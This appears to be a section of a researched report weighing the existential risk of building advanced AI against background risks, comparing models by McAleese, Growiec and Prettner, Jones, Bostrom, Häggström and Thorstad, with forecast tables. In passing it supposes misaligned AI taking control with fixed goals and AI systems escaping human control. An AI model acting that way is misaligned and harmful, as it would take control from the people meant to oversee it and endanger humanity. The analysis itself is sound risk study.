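With a constant background hazard, waiting forever is always a mistake. At 0.1% a year, humanity's chance of surviving a thousand years without AI is 37%, and its chance of surviving ten thousand is 0.005%. The chance keeps falling towards zero, so over a long enough period any AI with some chance of working offers better odds. If safety research achieved nothing (k = 0), any AI risk below 100% would be acceptable under the formula.

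The argument fails if the background hazard keeps falling, as in the earlier nuclear example. A hazard that started at 0.1% a year and fell by a fiftieth each year would add up to a risk of only about 5% over all future time. If researchers could never get AI's own risk below 6%, humanity would be more likely to survive by never deploying AI. Even if they could reduce that risk much further, it would be best to wait longer, because the acceptable AI risk would fall along with the hazard.

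The argument also requires AI to remove all of the danger. An AI that halved a constant hazard would leave eventual extinction just as certain, only later. People could then compare expected lifespans instead. At a constant hazard r, humanity's expected lifespan is 1/r years, or 1,000 years at 0.1% a year. An AI that removes a share f of the hazard raises this to 1/[(1 − f)r] if it works, so it increases the expected lifespan whenever

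a < f

An AI that halved the annual background risk would be worth a risk of up to 50%, even if the background risk were only one in a million a year. The size of the background risk doesn't matter because a lower one leaves more time for the benefit to accumulate. The result therefore depends on the background risk staying constant, and on AI's protection lasting, for up to millions of years. Over a single century, an AI that halved a 9% background risk would be worth a risk of only about 4.7%.

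### McAleese's comparison

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) estimated how much existential risk delaying AI would add and how much it would remove. He took the background risks from Ord's table and divided them into state risks and one-off step risks from new technologies. The state risks are natural hazards, nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, which together add about 0.003% a year. He assumed that each year of alignment research would lower AI's risk by one percentage point. Waiting a year would therefore remove about 300 times as much risk as it added.

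McAleese concluded that, if these were the only other dangers, people could delay superintelligent AI for a thousand years without accumulating much risk. At 0.003% a year, the total would be about 3%.

Including the step risks makes the comparison closer. Ord's figures for engineered pandemics and for other and unforeseen human-made causes combine to about 8% a century, or a little under 0.09% a year if spread evenly. Waiting would still remove about eleven times as much risk as it added.

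Step risks may not be spread evenly over time, though. Suppose a dangerous biotechnology will arrive in 2040 with a one-off risk of 3.3%, and aligned AI could remove that risk if it arrived first. Delaying AI from 2039 to 2041 would give up as much as 3.3 points of protection for two points of alignment progress. Delaying it from 2041 to 2043 would give up none, because people would already have faced the biotechnology's risk. This is the paper's best argument for hurrying, and it requires knowing roughly when the other technologies will arrive.

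McAleese thought that speeding up AI might reduce total risk if the other step risks were larger than AI's, and that delaying it would reduce total risk if they were smaller. But even if the other dangers were larger in total, waiting could be right for as long as research lowered AI's risk each year by more than those dangers added. He also suggested slowing all the dangerous technologies together, including AI, while speeding up the protective ones. That would give alignment research more time without leaving people to face the other technologies alone.

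### How much depends on one point a year

The one-point figure is a guess. McAleese estimated a 50% chance that superintelligent AI would cause a catastrophe if built in 2022. He guessed that solving the alignment problem would take about 50 years, with roughly linear progress. He called these estimates very uncertain, but argued that they only needed to be accurate to within a factor of ten, because other existential risks differ by much more than that.

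Waiting would still lower total risk from the state risks alone if the guess were a hundred times too high. With the step risks included, a guess ten times too high would leave a gain of 0.1 points a year against added risk of up to 0.09 points, so the gain might barely exceed the added risk.

The guess also fits badly with Ord's 10% estimate for AI risk. At one point a year, that risk would disappear in ten years, not 50. Ord's figure already allows for future safety work, so it isn't the risk of deploying AI today. But starting from 10% and keeping the 50 years would give a reduction of 0.2 points a year, still about twice the risk added by each year of waiting.

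Research often brings diminishing returns, so a constant percentage fall in AI risk may be more realistic than a straight-line fall. McAleese would count the problem as solved when the risk reached about 1 in 1,000. To get there from 50% in 50 years, the risk would have to fall by about 12% a year. The first year would cut it by about 6 percentage points and the last by about a hundredth of a point. With a background hazard of 0.09% a year, the best time to deploy AI would be after about 34 years, when its risk had fallen to 0.7%, because waiting the final 16 years would add more background risk than it removed from AI.

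Waiting could even make AI more dangerous. McAleese points out that as computer hardware gets cheaper, more organisations will be able to build superintelligent AI, including some that can't afford a safety team. War or worsening relations between governments could also make cooperation harder. If such changes raised AI's risk faster than research lowered it, k would be negative and a delay would increase both kinds of risk. The value of a delay therefore depends on what people do during it, not just on how long it lasts.

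### An economic planner

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, asked how much extinction risk a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for faster economic growth. In their baseline case, the economy grows by 1.75% a year if people stay in charge and by 30% a year if a well-aligned AI takes over. A misaligned AI kills everyone immediately. The planner discounts future wellbeing by 3% a year and accepts AI only if the risk of extinction is below 0.28%. (One passage in the paper gives 0.0028%, but its table and its discussion of the results both support 0.28%.)

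The limit is low because extra wealth adds less and less to wellbeing. The paper measures wellbeing from consumption C as

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

where C = 1 is the least a person needs to survive and θ measures aversion to risk. In the baseline case, θ is 1.5 and wellbeing can never exceed 2, however rich people become. If they are already close to that ceiling, even enormous growth can't make up for a small chance of losing everything.

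How close people today are to the ceiling depends on the starting level of consumption. The published limits are consistent with a starting level of about 47,000 times subsistence, which puts people at 99.5% of the ceiling. That multiple seems far too high. It looks like annual consumption in dollars, which assumes that survival costs one dollar a year. If people consumed 100 times subsistence, they would be at 90% of the ceiling, and the limit would rise from 0.28% to about 6%.

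The choice of θ matters even more. With θ at 1, wellbeing has no ceiling and the planner accepts an extinction risk of up to 45%, but with θ at 2 the limit falls to about 0.001%. Growiec and Prettner prefer values above 1 because most studies of individual behaviour support them. They admit that a person's willingness to take financial risks may be a poor guide to humanity's willingness to risk extinction.

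### Adding protection to the economic model

The baseline case includes no danger except AI. Growiec and Prettner note that a constant background hazard would have the same effect as a higher discount rate if AI left the hazard unchanged. Adding Ord's background risk of 9% a century, or 0.094% a year, therefore hardly changes the 0.28%.

But if AI removed that hazard and every other baseline figure stayed the same, the limit would rise to about 3.3%. That protection would be worth more than ten times as much to the planner as raising growth from 1.75% to 30%. Nearly everyone in this model is already close to the highest possible wellbeing, so AI can benefit them mainly by giving them more time at that level.

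Growiec and Prettner accept that such protection would strengthen the case for AI, but they give two reasons not to rely on it. AI might raise the background hazard by designing pathogens or making nuclear escalation easier. They also think AI's risk is "several orders of magnitude greater" than the background risk it might reduce.

Ord's figures, some of which Growiec and Prettner cite, do not support the second reason. His 10% for AI is about 1,000 times his rounded total of 1 in 10,000 for natural hazards, but only 2.7 times his total for all named causes other than AI, and 1.1 times the total once "other" and unforeseen causes are included. They also say that AI without guaranteed alignment would probably cut humanity's expected lifespan to a few decades, which would require near-certain catastrophe. At Ord's background rate, humanity's expected lifespan is about 1,060 years, and a one-time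 AI risk of 10% would reduce it to about 950 even if AI provided no protection.

Their conclusion still holds after this correction if AI is as dangerous as Ord thinks, since his 10% is well above both limits, 0.28% and 3.3%. It might not hold with a lower estimate. The superforecasters' 1% for extinction by 2100, if people build general AI by 2070, falls between the two limits.

### Longer lives and faster growth

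*The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), by the economist Charles Jones, models a similar planner but lets the planner choose how long to run an AI that speeds up growth and carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. In Bostrom's summary, the best running time depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and the planner accepts much more total risk if AI also lowers ordinary mortality.

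Longer life changes the answer because an extra year doesn't lose its value the way extra consumption does. For example, suppose that people have 40 years left on average, and that AI would double this to 80 but bring no other benefit. With the same 3% discount rate and a constant chance of dying each year, the planner would accept an extinction risk of up to about 23%. That is about 80 times the limit that Growiec and Prettner derived from faster growth.

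Trammell and Aschenbrenner model the hazard itself, which rises with consumption and falls as people give up more of their output for safety. As people grow richer, they value another year of life more and another purchase less, so they spend a larger share on safety. The hazard can therefore rise at first and fall later. An earlier version by Aschenbrenner alone concluded that faster growth can improve humanity's long-run chances of survival by shortening the dangerous period, even if it raises the risk in the short run.

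Suppose a society faces a hazard of 0.2% a year for a hundred years before it is rich enough to remove the danger. Its total risk is about 18%. If it grew twice as fast and got through the same stages in fifty years, the total would be about 9.5%.

This supports faster growth only for state risks, and hurrying towards a step risk may leave less time to prepare. The benefit also requires people to keep increasing their spending on safety. Growiec and Prettner consider an AI that takes control with fixed goals and never learns to spend more on safety as the danger grows. The hazard then keeps rising with consumption and extinction eventually becomes certain, so faster growth would only make it happen sooner.

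### Ordinary death as the background

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* uses the same kind of comparison but changes what counts as the background risk. He counts only people now alive, so the background risk is ordinary death. His simplest model, which gave the 97% limit, favours launching AI if

a < 1 − m₁/m₀

where m₀ is the yearly chance of death now and m₁ is the chance after a successful launch. This is the same as the result for humanity's expected lifespan, a < f, with an AI that removes 97% of the yearly risk of death.

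The 97% applies only if the choice is between launching now and never launching. Bostrom's next model allows waiting, and the acceptable risk becomes

a = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k)

If AI's risk falls by 10% a year, people should launch AI once the risk reaches about 19%. If the risk starts at 50%, that takes 9 or 10 years. With the same starting risk and rate of safety progress, the waiting model for extinction gave a wait of 39 years and a final risk of 1%. The whole difference comes from replacing a yearly extinction hazard of 0.1% with a yearly death rate of 2.5%, most of which AI would remove.

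Bostrom finds that both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. In the same example, if AI's risk fell by only 1% a year, people should launch immediately at 50% risk, because waiting would expose them to more risk of dying from other causes than it removed from AI. If it fell by 63% a year, they should wait about three years, by which time most of the risk would be gone. Rates in between lead to the longest waits.

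He expects progress to be fastest just after a system capable of superintelligence exists, when researchers can test the system itself instead of guessing about it. In many of his cases, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If tests can show how dangerous a system is, he recommends deciding in advance how to respond to the results rather than fixing a launch date.

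In the model, a better life after superintelligence favours an earlier launch, but only up to a point, after which the chance of living to see it matters more than how good it would be. If people dislike gambling with their lifespan, the best launch date is somewhat later. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and may not live to benefit from a delay, so giving extra weight to the worst off usually favours launching sooner.

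The case for hurrying would weaken if medicine could slow ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom's example is a 90% fall in the rate of age-related decline, expected within five years. Most people could then survive a 50-year delay, and it might be worth waiting that long for AI to become much safer. If ordinary medicine could lower death rates as far as AI could, m₀ would equal m₁ and the simplest model would give no reason to accept any AI risk.

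### Bostrom's caveats and Häggström's objections

Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Nobody fully controls when superintelligence arrives, and attempts to delay it could go wrong. A pause might push development into military programmes or less careful countries, and a temporary ban might become permanent. Hardware could also get cheaper and algorithms better during a pause, making progress more sudden afterwards. He has told critics that he doesn't endorse the focus on existing people as a complete moral view, but regards it as one view worth working out.

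The mathematician Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, thinks this caution is not enough. He objects first that the analysis leaves out future generations, who were central to Bostrom's earlier work. In a calculation based only on the lifespans of existing people, eight billion deaths in one day are worse than eight billion deaths over the next century only because more years of life are lost, and the end of humanity adds nothing to that loss.

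Häggström also objects that Bostrom measures people's wellbeing and mostly ignores their preferences. Many people care about what happens after they die. Bostrom does consider concern for relatives and friends, and argues that it roughly cancels out because the young and the old care about each other, but this covers only people already alive. Häggström expects that almost nobody, if asked, would accept even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in return for living to 1,000, though he offers no survey to support this.

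The 97% limit falls to the levels in the other models only if people care a fairly large amount about humanity's survival. Suppose that AI would remove a 9% background risk over the century, and that each living person valued humanity's survival as much as X extra years of their own life. If X were 1,400, as much as the long life that AI might provide, the limit would be about 53%. If X were 14,000, it would be about 17%, and as X grew further it would approach the 9% background risk. These limits assume that people must choose between AI now and never, and allowing them to wait would lower the limits.

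Häggström's third objection is about consent. He thinks that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but that developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent. His comparison with surgery makes the omission more noticeable, because a surgeon needs the patient's consent even for an operation the surgeon believes would lengthen the patient's life.

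Häggström also accuses Bostrom of setting up a motte-and-bailey, in which someone advances a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim would be that humanity should hurry, and the modest one that hurrying follows from a single moral view. Bostrom openly limits the analysis to existing people in the paper's title and introduction. But he also calls surgery the "appropriate analogy" for developing superintelligence without repeating that restriction, and a policymaker could easily remember the analogy without it.

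## How the verdict changes with the figures chosen

The break-even formula counts only catastrophes, so its verdict depends on whose estimates go into it. Rearranging the formula gives the share of the background risk that AI would have to remove to make up for its own risk:

required share = [a / (1 − a)] ÷ [b / (1 − b)]

This is the odds of an AI catastrophe divided by the odds of a background one. When both risks are small, it is close to a / b. If it is above 100%, AI adds more risk than it could remove even by preventing every other catastrophe.

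### Five sets of estimates

The table compares each source's AI figure with the same source's background risk. The named background covers specific hazards such as war and disease, and the full background adds other or unforeseen causes. Most of the figures come from Ord's table, the 2022 tournament and the 2008 conference survey. The last row uses estimates from Grilo's *Probability of extinction for various types of catastrophes* (2022), which predate his much lower figure for nuclear war. The required shares were calculated for this report from the published figures, not by the forecasters.

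| Source | AI's own risk | Named background | Required share | Full background | Required share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, natural hazards only | 10% | 0.01% | Over 100,000% | n/a | n/a |
| Ord | 10% | 3.7% | 290% | 9.0% | 112% |
| Ord, if people build superhuman AI | 20% | 3.7% | 660% | 9.0% | 250% |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.09% | 420% | 0.62% | 61% |
| Superforecasters, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 0.09% | 1,100% | 0.62% | 162% |
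| Tournament experts | 3% | 1.6% | 195% | 3% | 100% |
| Tournament experts, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 6% | 1.6% | 400% | 3% | 206% |
| 2008 survey | 5% | 11.6% | 40% | 15% | 30% |
| Grilo, 2022 | 2.8% | 0.77% | 370% | 1.5% | 196% |

For the tournament groups, the full background is the median for all causes minus the median for AI. The experts' named background leaves out asteroids and volcanoes, but including them would hardly change it. Ord's figures cover a century, while the others run to 2100.

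Protection from natural hazards alone can't justify AI's risk on any of these figures. Even if we replaced Ord's 0.01% a century for natural risk with the 0.115% estimated from humanity's survival record, his 10% for AI would be about 87 times the natural risk.

### The effect of residual risk

If only named hazards are counted, AI's risk exceeds the bar by a factor of about three with Ord's figures and about four with the superforecasters'. Adding the residual raises the bar close to AI's risk with Ord's figures and above it with the superforecasters', so the verdict depends on the residual, the part of the background risk that nobody can describe.

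Ord did give figures for his residual, but he also said that each of his estimates could be three times too high or too low, a range wide enough to change the verdict. With the same 9% background, AI would have to remove 35% of the other dangers to offset its own risk if that risk is 3.3%, and over 400%, which is impossible, if it is 30%.

The superforecasters' residual comes from subtracting medians, which can leave a gap even if nobody expects an unforeseen danger. The individual forecasts offer a partial check. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion* (Grilo, 2024) combines the forecasts of about 160 participants, both superforecasters and experts, excluding answers of exactly zero. The last two columns below are calculated from those results.

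| Way of combining forecasts | All causes, per year | AI, per year | Everything else, per year | Required share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | 0.0136% | 0.0055% | 0.0081% | 67% |
| Median | 0.0287% | 0.0129% | 0.0158% | 82% |
| Average | 0.165% | 0.120% | 0.045% | 267% |

The same people's forecasts give opposite verdicts depending on how one combines them. Only averages add up across causes, so subtraction is safest in the last row, which uses averages, although slightly different sets of people answered each question. AI clearly fails in that row. But a few very worried participants largely determine the averages. Among the non-zero forecasts for AI, the 95th percentile is about 490,000 times the 5th.

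Using averages instead of medians also leaves much less of the total for unforeseen dangers. AI, nuclear war and natural causes other than disease make up about half of the total on medians but about 90% on averages, and the remaining 10% includes all disease as well as unforeseen dangers. Much of the superforecasters' apparent residual may therefore come from using medians. Grilo's figures mix the two groups, so they can't be used to work out how much.

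### Assuming that people build AGI

The break-even test should use AI's risk if people do build it. Using the superforecasters' 1% estimate for that case raises the required share from 61% to 162%, so AI fails again even with the residual included. The experts' required share rises from 100% to 206%. Ord's 10% accounts for a 50% chance that people don't build superhuman AI this century. If they do, his estimate is 20%, and AI would have to remove two and a half times his total background risk.

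The superforecasters' 1% may be too low for this comparison, because the median forecast without the assumption was 0.225% among the people who gave it, compared with 0.38% for the full group. If the full group had raised its forecast by the same factor, it would have given about 1.7%.

The 1% may also be too high. As Hadshar quotes it, the follow-up question was about the probability of human extinction if AGI had arrived by 2070, and didn't specify AI as the cause. The institute reports the answers as AI risk, but some respondents may have included nuclear war and disease. If other causes made up more than about 0.4 points of the 1%, AI's own share would be below 0.62% and it could pass. If everyone read the question this way, the 1% would be the risk from all causes, the same as the superforecasters' overall forecast, and AGI would make little difference to the total. The 162% therefore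 makes the verdict on the superforecasters' figures look more secure than it is.

### Why the 2008 survey passes

The 2008 survey is the only set of estimates in which AI passes when only named hazards are counted. Removing the 5.5% its respondents gave to nanotechnology raises the required share from 40% to about 81%. If their 1% for nuclear war also replaces their 4% for all wars, the share rises to about 166% and AI fails. Accepting the survey's verdict therefore means sharing its respondents' worries about nanotechnology and non-nuclear wars.

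Grilo built his 2022 table from Metaculus forecasts of how likely various catastrophes were to kill more than 10% or 95% of the population. He then used guesses, mostly by Luisa Rodriguez, about how likely the survivors would be to die out. If more than 95% of people died, the guessed chance of extinction was about 25% if infrastructure and climate were unharmed and 55% if both were badly damaged.

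The Metaculus forecasts were inconsistent because they gave AI a higher chance of killing 95% of people than all causes together. As a result, Grilo's extinction risk came out at 2.84% for AI but only 1.77% for any cause. Subtracting the AI risk from the total would give a negative background risk, so the table above adds up the separate hazards instead. Grilo's later estimates make AI look much worse by comparison, putting its risk at 0.1% a century, about 1.7 million times his figure for nuclear war.

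### The same figures in the waiting model

In the waiting model, where people can delay AI, the highest acceptable AI risk is r / (k + r), where r is the yearly background hazard and k is the yearly rate at which safety research reduces AI's risk. The table assumes that k is 10% and that successful AI would remove all the background risk.

| Background used | Yearly hazard | Accepted AI risk | Same source's AI figure |
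|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 survey, full | 0.17% | 1.7% | 5% |
| Ord, full | 0.094% | 0.9% | 10% |
| Tournament experts, full | 0.039% | 0.4% | 3% |
| Ord, named hazards | 0.037% | 0.4% | 10% |
| Grilo (2022), full | 0.019% | 0.2% | 2.8% |
| Superforecasters, full | 0.008% | 0.08% | 0.38% |
| Superforecasters, named hazards | 0.0012% | 0.01% | 0.38% |
| Ord, natural hazards only | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 10% |

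Every set of figures now favours waiting, including the 2008 survey. With the superforecasters' full background risk, a year of research would cut AI's risk by about 0.038 percentage points, while the other dangers would add about 0.008. Including the residual raises the accepted risk but doesn't change the verdict.

The assumed speed of safety research matters more. If research lowered AI's risk by only 1% a year, the accepted risk would be about 15% on the 2008 survey's figures, 3.8% on the experts' and 0.8% on the superforecasters'. Each is higher than the same source's estimate of AI risk, so deploying AI at once would be better on all three sets of figures. Waiting would still be slightly better on Ord's figures, which give an accepted risk of 8.6%. Waiting would again be better on both tournament groups' figures if their higher AI estimates, which assume AGI arrives by 2070, were used.

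Published estimates of AI risk usually allow for safety work that hasn't happened yet, and some include futures in which nobody builds advanced AI. The risk of deploying it today is therefore probably higher than the figures in the last column, which strengthens the case for waiting.

### Extinction set against existential catastrophe

Ord's 9% estimate of the risk without AI covers existential catastrophe, while the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate of the risk from AI covers only extinction. Comparing the two makes AI look safer than a shared definition would, because Ord's figure includes permanent collapse and the superforecasters' figure leaves out an AI takeover with survivors.

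Grilo's 2022 inputs show how far the choice of outcome can change the verdict.

| Outcome | AI | Other hazards added together | Required share |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die | 9.6% | 29% | 26% |
| More than 95% of people die | 7.2% | 3.4% | 222% |
| Extinction | 2.8% | 1.5% | 196% |

The Metaculus forecasters expected three-quarters of the AI disasters that killed a tenth of humanity to kill nearly everyone, but only 4% of the nuclear ones. The superforecasters' figures show a similar pattern. If we use their estimate of the full background risk, AI would have to remove about 29% of the other risk of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity to offset the risk it adds, but 61% of the other extinction risk. The same figures can therefore make AI worth the risk to someone mainly worried about very large death tolls, but not to someone mainly worried about extinction.

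Permanent collapse could also change the result. The superforecasters' estimates for the named non-AI hazards add up to a 5.85% chance of catastrophe, nearly all of it with survivors. If about one in fourteen catastrophes with survivors led to permanent collapse, including those caused by AI, the existential risk from these hazards would equal AI's, at about 0.5% each. This calculation leaves out AI takeovers that kill few people, which would raise only AI's risk.

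### Background forecasts that already assume AI

The background should describe a world without advanced AI, but most forecasters expected advanced AI to arrive. Astral Codex Ten estimates from the tournament's answers that participants gave AGI roughly an 80% chance of arriving by 2100. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that the organisers also asked for forecasts that took everything into account, so participants had to make their own assumptions about future policy and technology.

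If they expected AI to reduce other dangers, their background figures are too low for the comparison. Suppose the superforecasters gave AGI an 80% chance and expected it to halve the other dangers, and treat it as arriving at the start of the period. Their 0.62% would then be an average of futures with and without AI, and the background without AI would be

0.62% / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1.03%

With an AI risk of 1%, the required share falls from 162% to about 97%. AI still fails, because it is expected to remove only half. It would pass only if the expected share were more than about 70%.

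The correction could also go the other way. Hadshar reports that one team thought AI might make a nuclear first strike either more or less possible, and might help people design both bioweapons and countermeasures. If the superforecasters expected AI to make the other dangers a quarter worse on balance, the background risk without AI would be only 0.52%, and the required share would be about 194%. Asking forecasters for background figures both with and without AI would remove the need to guess the correction.

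### AI-assisted pandemics

Many tournament participants imagined AI causing a catastrophe by creating or releasing a pathogen, and some imagined it leading to nuclear war. The same deaths could therefore be counted in their forecasts for both AI and disease or war. The biorisk experts' forecasts suggest this kind of double counting. The experts gave extinction from engineered pathogens a much higher probability than the superforecasters did, but the two groups made similar forecasts for laboratory escapes and bioweapons. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* suggests that the experts may have been thinking of routes the other questions didn't cover, such as an AI deliberately releasing a pathogen.

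Suppose that 1 point of Ord's 3.3% for engineered pandemics comes from attacks that would be impossible without AI.

| Where the 1 point appears | AI's risk | Full background | Required share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 10% | 9% | 112% |
| Both sides | 11% | 9% | 125% |
| AI only | 11% | 8% | 142% |

The last row is the right one for deciding whether to build AI, because none of these attacks would happen without it. In the other two rows, AI gets credit for preventing attacks that it made possible.

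Ord's AI estimate covers only unaligned systems, so a pandemic that a terrorist engineered with an obedient AI would probably fall under engineered pandemics in his table. Anyone who uses his figures without moving such cases to the AI estimate will underestimate the share of non-AI risk that AI has to remove to offset its own.

### Figures from different sources

Taking AI's risk from one source and the background risk from another can produce almost any verdict. The table gives the required share for each combination of Ord's and the superforecasters' figures.

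| | Ord's full background (9%) | Superforecasters' full background (0.62%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ord's AI risk (10%) | 112% | 1,780% |
| Superforecasters' AI risk (0.38%) | 3.9% | 61% |

The two mixed combinations differ by a factor of about 460, while the two unmixed ones differ by less than a factor of two. The mixed ones also describe views few people seem to hold. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that participants who estimated higher risks from AI also tended to estimate higher risks from disease and nuclear weapons. Whatever makes someone cautious or pessimistic about one danger seems to affect their other estimates too.

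Some of the strongest sceptics fit the same pattern. James Fodor, who thought Ord's AI estimate far too high, put the risk at 0.05% over a century. Aird's database also lists his estimate for extinction from engineered pandemics, which is 0.0002%. On his figures AI is 250 times as dangerous, even though he considered only one way that AI could cause a catastrophe. Combining Fodor's figure for AI with Ord's for pandemics makes AI look much less dangerous than pandemics, a conclusion that neither man's own figures support.

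Combining one source's estimate of AI risk with another's estimate of background risk can also exaggerate the case against AI. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, put the risk of extinction from AI at 33%, then lowered it to between 20% and 25% after seeing the tournament results. Even 20% is about 40 times the most that would pass given the superforecasters' estimate of background risk, but Alexander may well think the other dangers are larger than the superforecasters do.

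Combining sources can make sense, such as asking nuclear specialists about war and AI specialists about AI. The experts' row in the main table does this for the named hazards. But the tournament's experts were not typical specialists. About 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

### Lasting risk and Thorstad's objection

All the figures in the main table stop after about a century. A longer period favours AI if both the background risk and AI's protection against it last. Suppose AI permanently halves a constant background risk. On Ord's full figures, this would offset a 10% AI risk after about 220 years. On the superforecasters' full background figure, it would offset a 1% AI risk after about 250 years, or about 1,700 years if only the hazards they named are counted. If only Ord's natural hazards are counted, offsetting a 10% AI risk would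 take about 210,000 years.

Thorstad points out that a lasting risk also lowers the value of surviving this century. Harris (2023), in *Summary*, describes the argument, from Thorstad's paper *High risk, low reward*. Let each century that humanity survives be worth v, and let the risk be r in every century. The expected value of the future is then

v × (1 − r) / r

At a risk of 20% a century, the future is worth four centuries, and at 2% it is worth 49. Halving the risk for this century alone adds half a century's value in both cases, because the smaller reduction at 2% protects a longer future. Removing this century's risk completely adds one century's value, whatever the starting risk. If later centuries are worth more than this one, the result is larger but still limited. At a risk close to the 2008 survey's 19%, Thorstad finds that reducing total risk by a tenth is worth between 0.5 and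 4.5 times as much as the present century.

A high risk in later centuries doesn't change the break-even test for an AI that protects people only this century, because it reduces what AI might save and what it might destroy by the same proportion. But it does weaken the claim that AI's protection is worth almost any sacrifice because humanity's future is so vast. If Ord's 9% risk continued in every century, humanity's expected future without AI would be only about ten centuries.

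A vast future requires the risk to fall to a very low level and stay there. Under what Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis, the risk is high for fewer than 50 centuries and then stays below 1% a century. He considers three reasons to believe this: humanity might become wiser, richer societies might spend more on safety, or people might settle other planets. He thinks the argument from safety spending is the best, but objects that new technology probably drives the worst risks more than consumption does, and that extra spending may not be enough to control them. Settling other planets would do little against bioterrorism or misaligned AI.

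Thorstad mentions in a footnote that AI might end the dangerous period, but doesn't assess the idea. A reader of Harris's summary objected that this possibility is the main reason most people believe in the time of perils. Someone else argued that aligned AI should permanently reduce the other existential risks. The blogger titotal replied that it might, but that expecting it to bring them all close to zero for the rest of time was wishful thinking. If AI permanently halved a risk of 20% per century, the expected value of the future would rise from four centuries' worth to nine, which is a large gain but not an astronomical one.

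Wei Dai, another reader, doubted that a risk of 10% a century could last, because an advanced civilisation could build defences against every known danger and would no longer face surprises from new technology. If people could reach that point without superintelligent AI, the risk from other sources would stop accumulating, and an AI catastrophe would destroy a very long future. The case for building risky AI is therefore strongest if the danger would last without AI and almost disappear with it.

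The case for AI over longer horizons also depends on AI's own risk being temporary. One commenter expected the danger of AI systems escaping human control to return every century for as long as those systems were much more capable than people. If AI removed 4.5 percentage points of a 9% background risk each century but added 5 points of its own, the total risk would be higher every century, and a longer horizon would make the comparison worse for AI.
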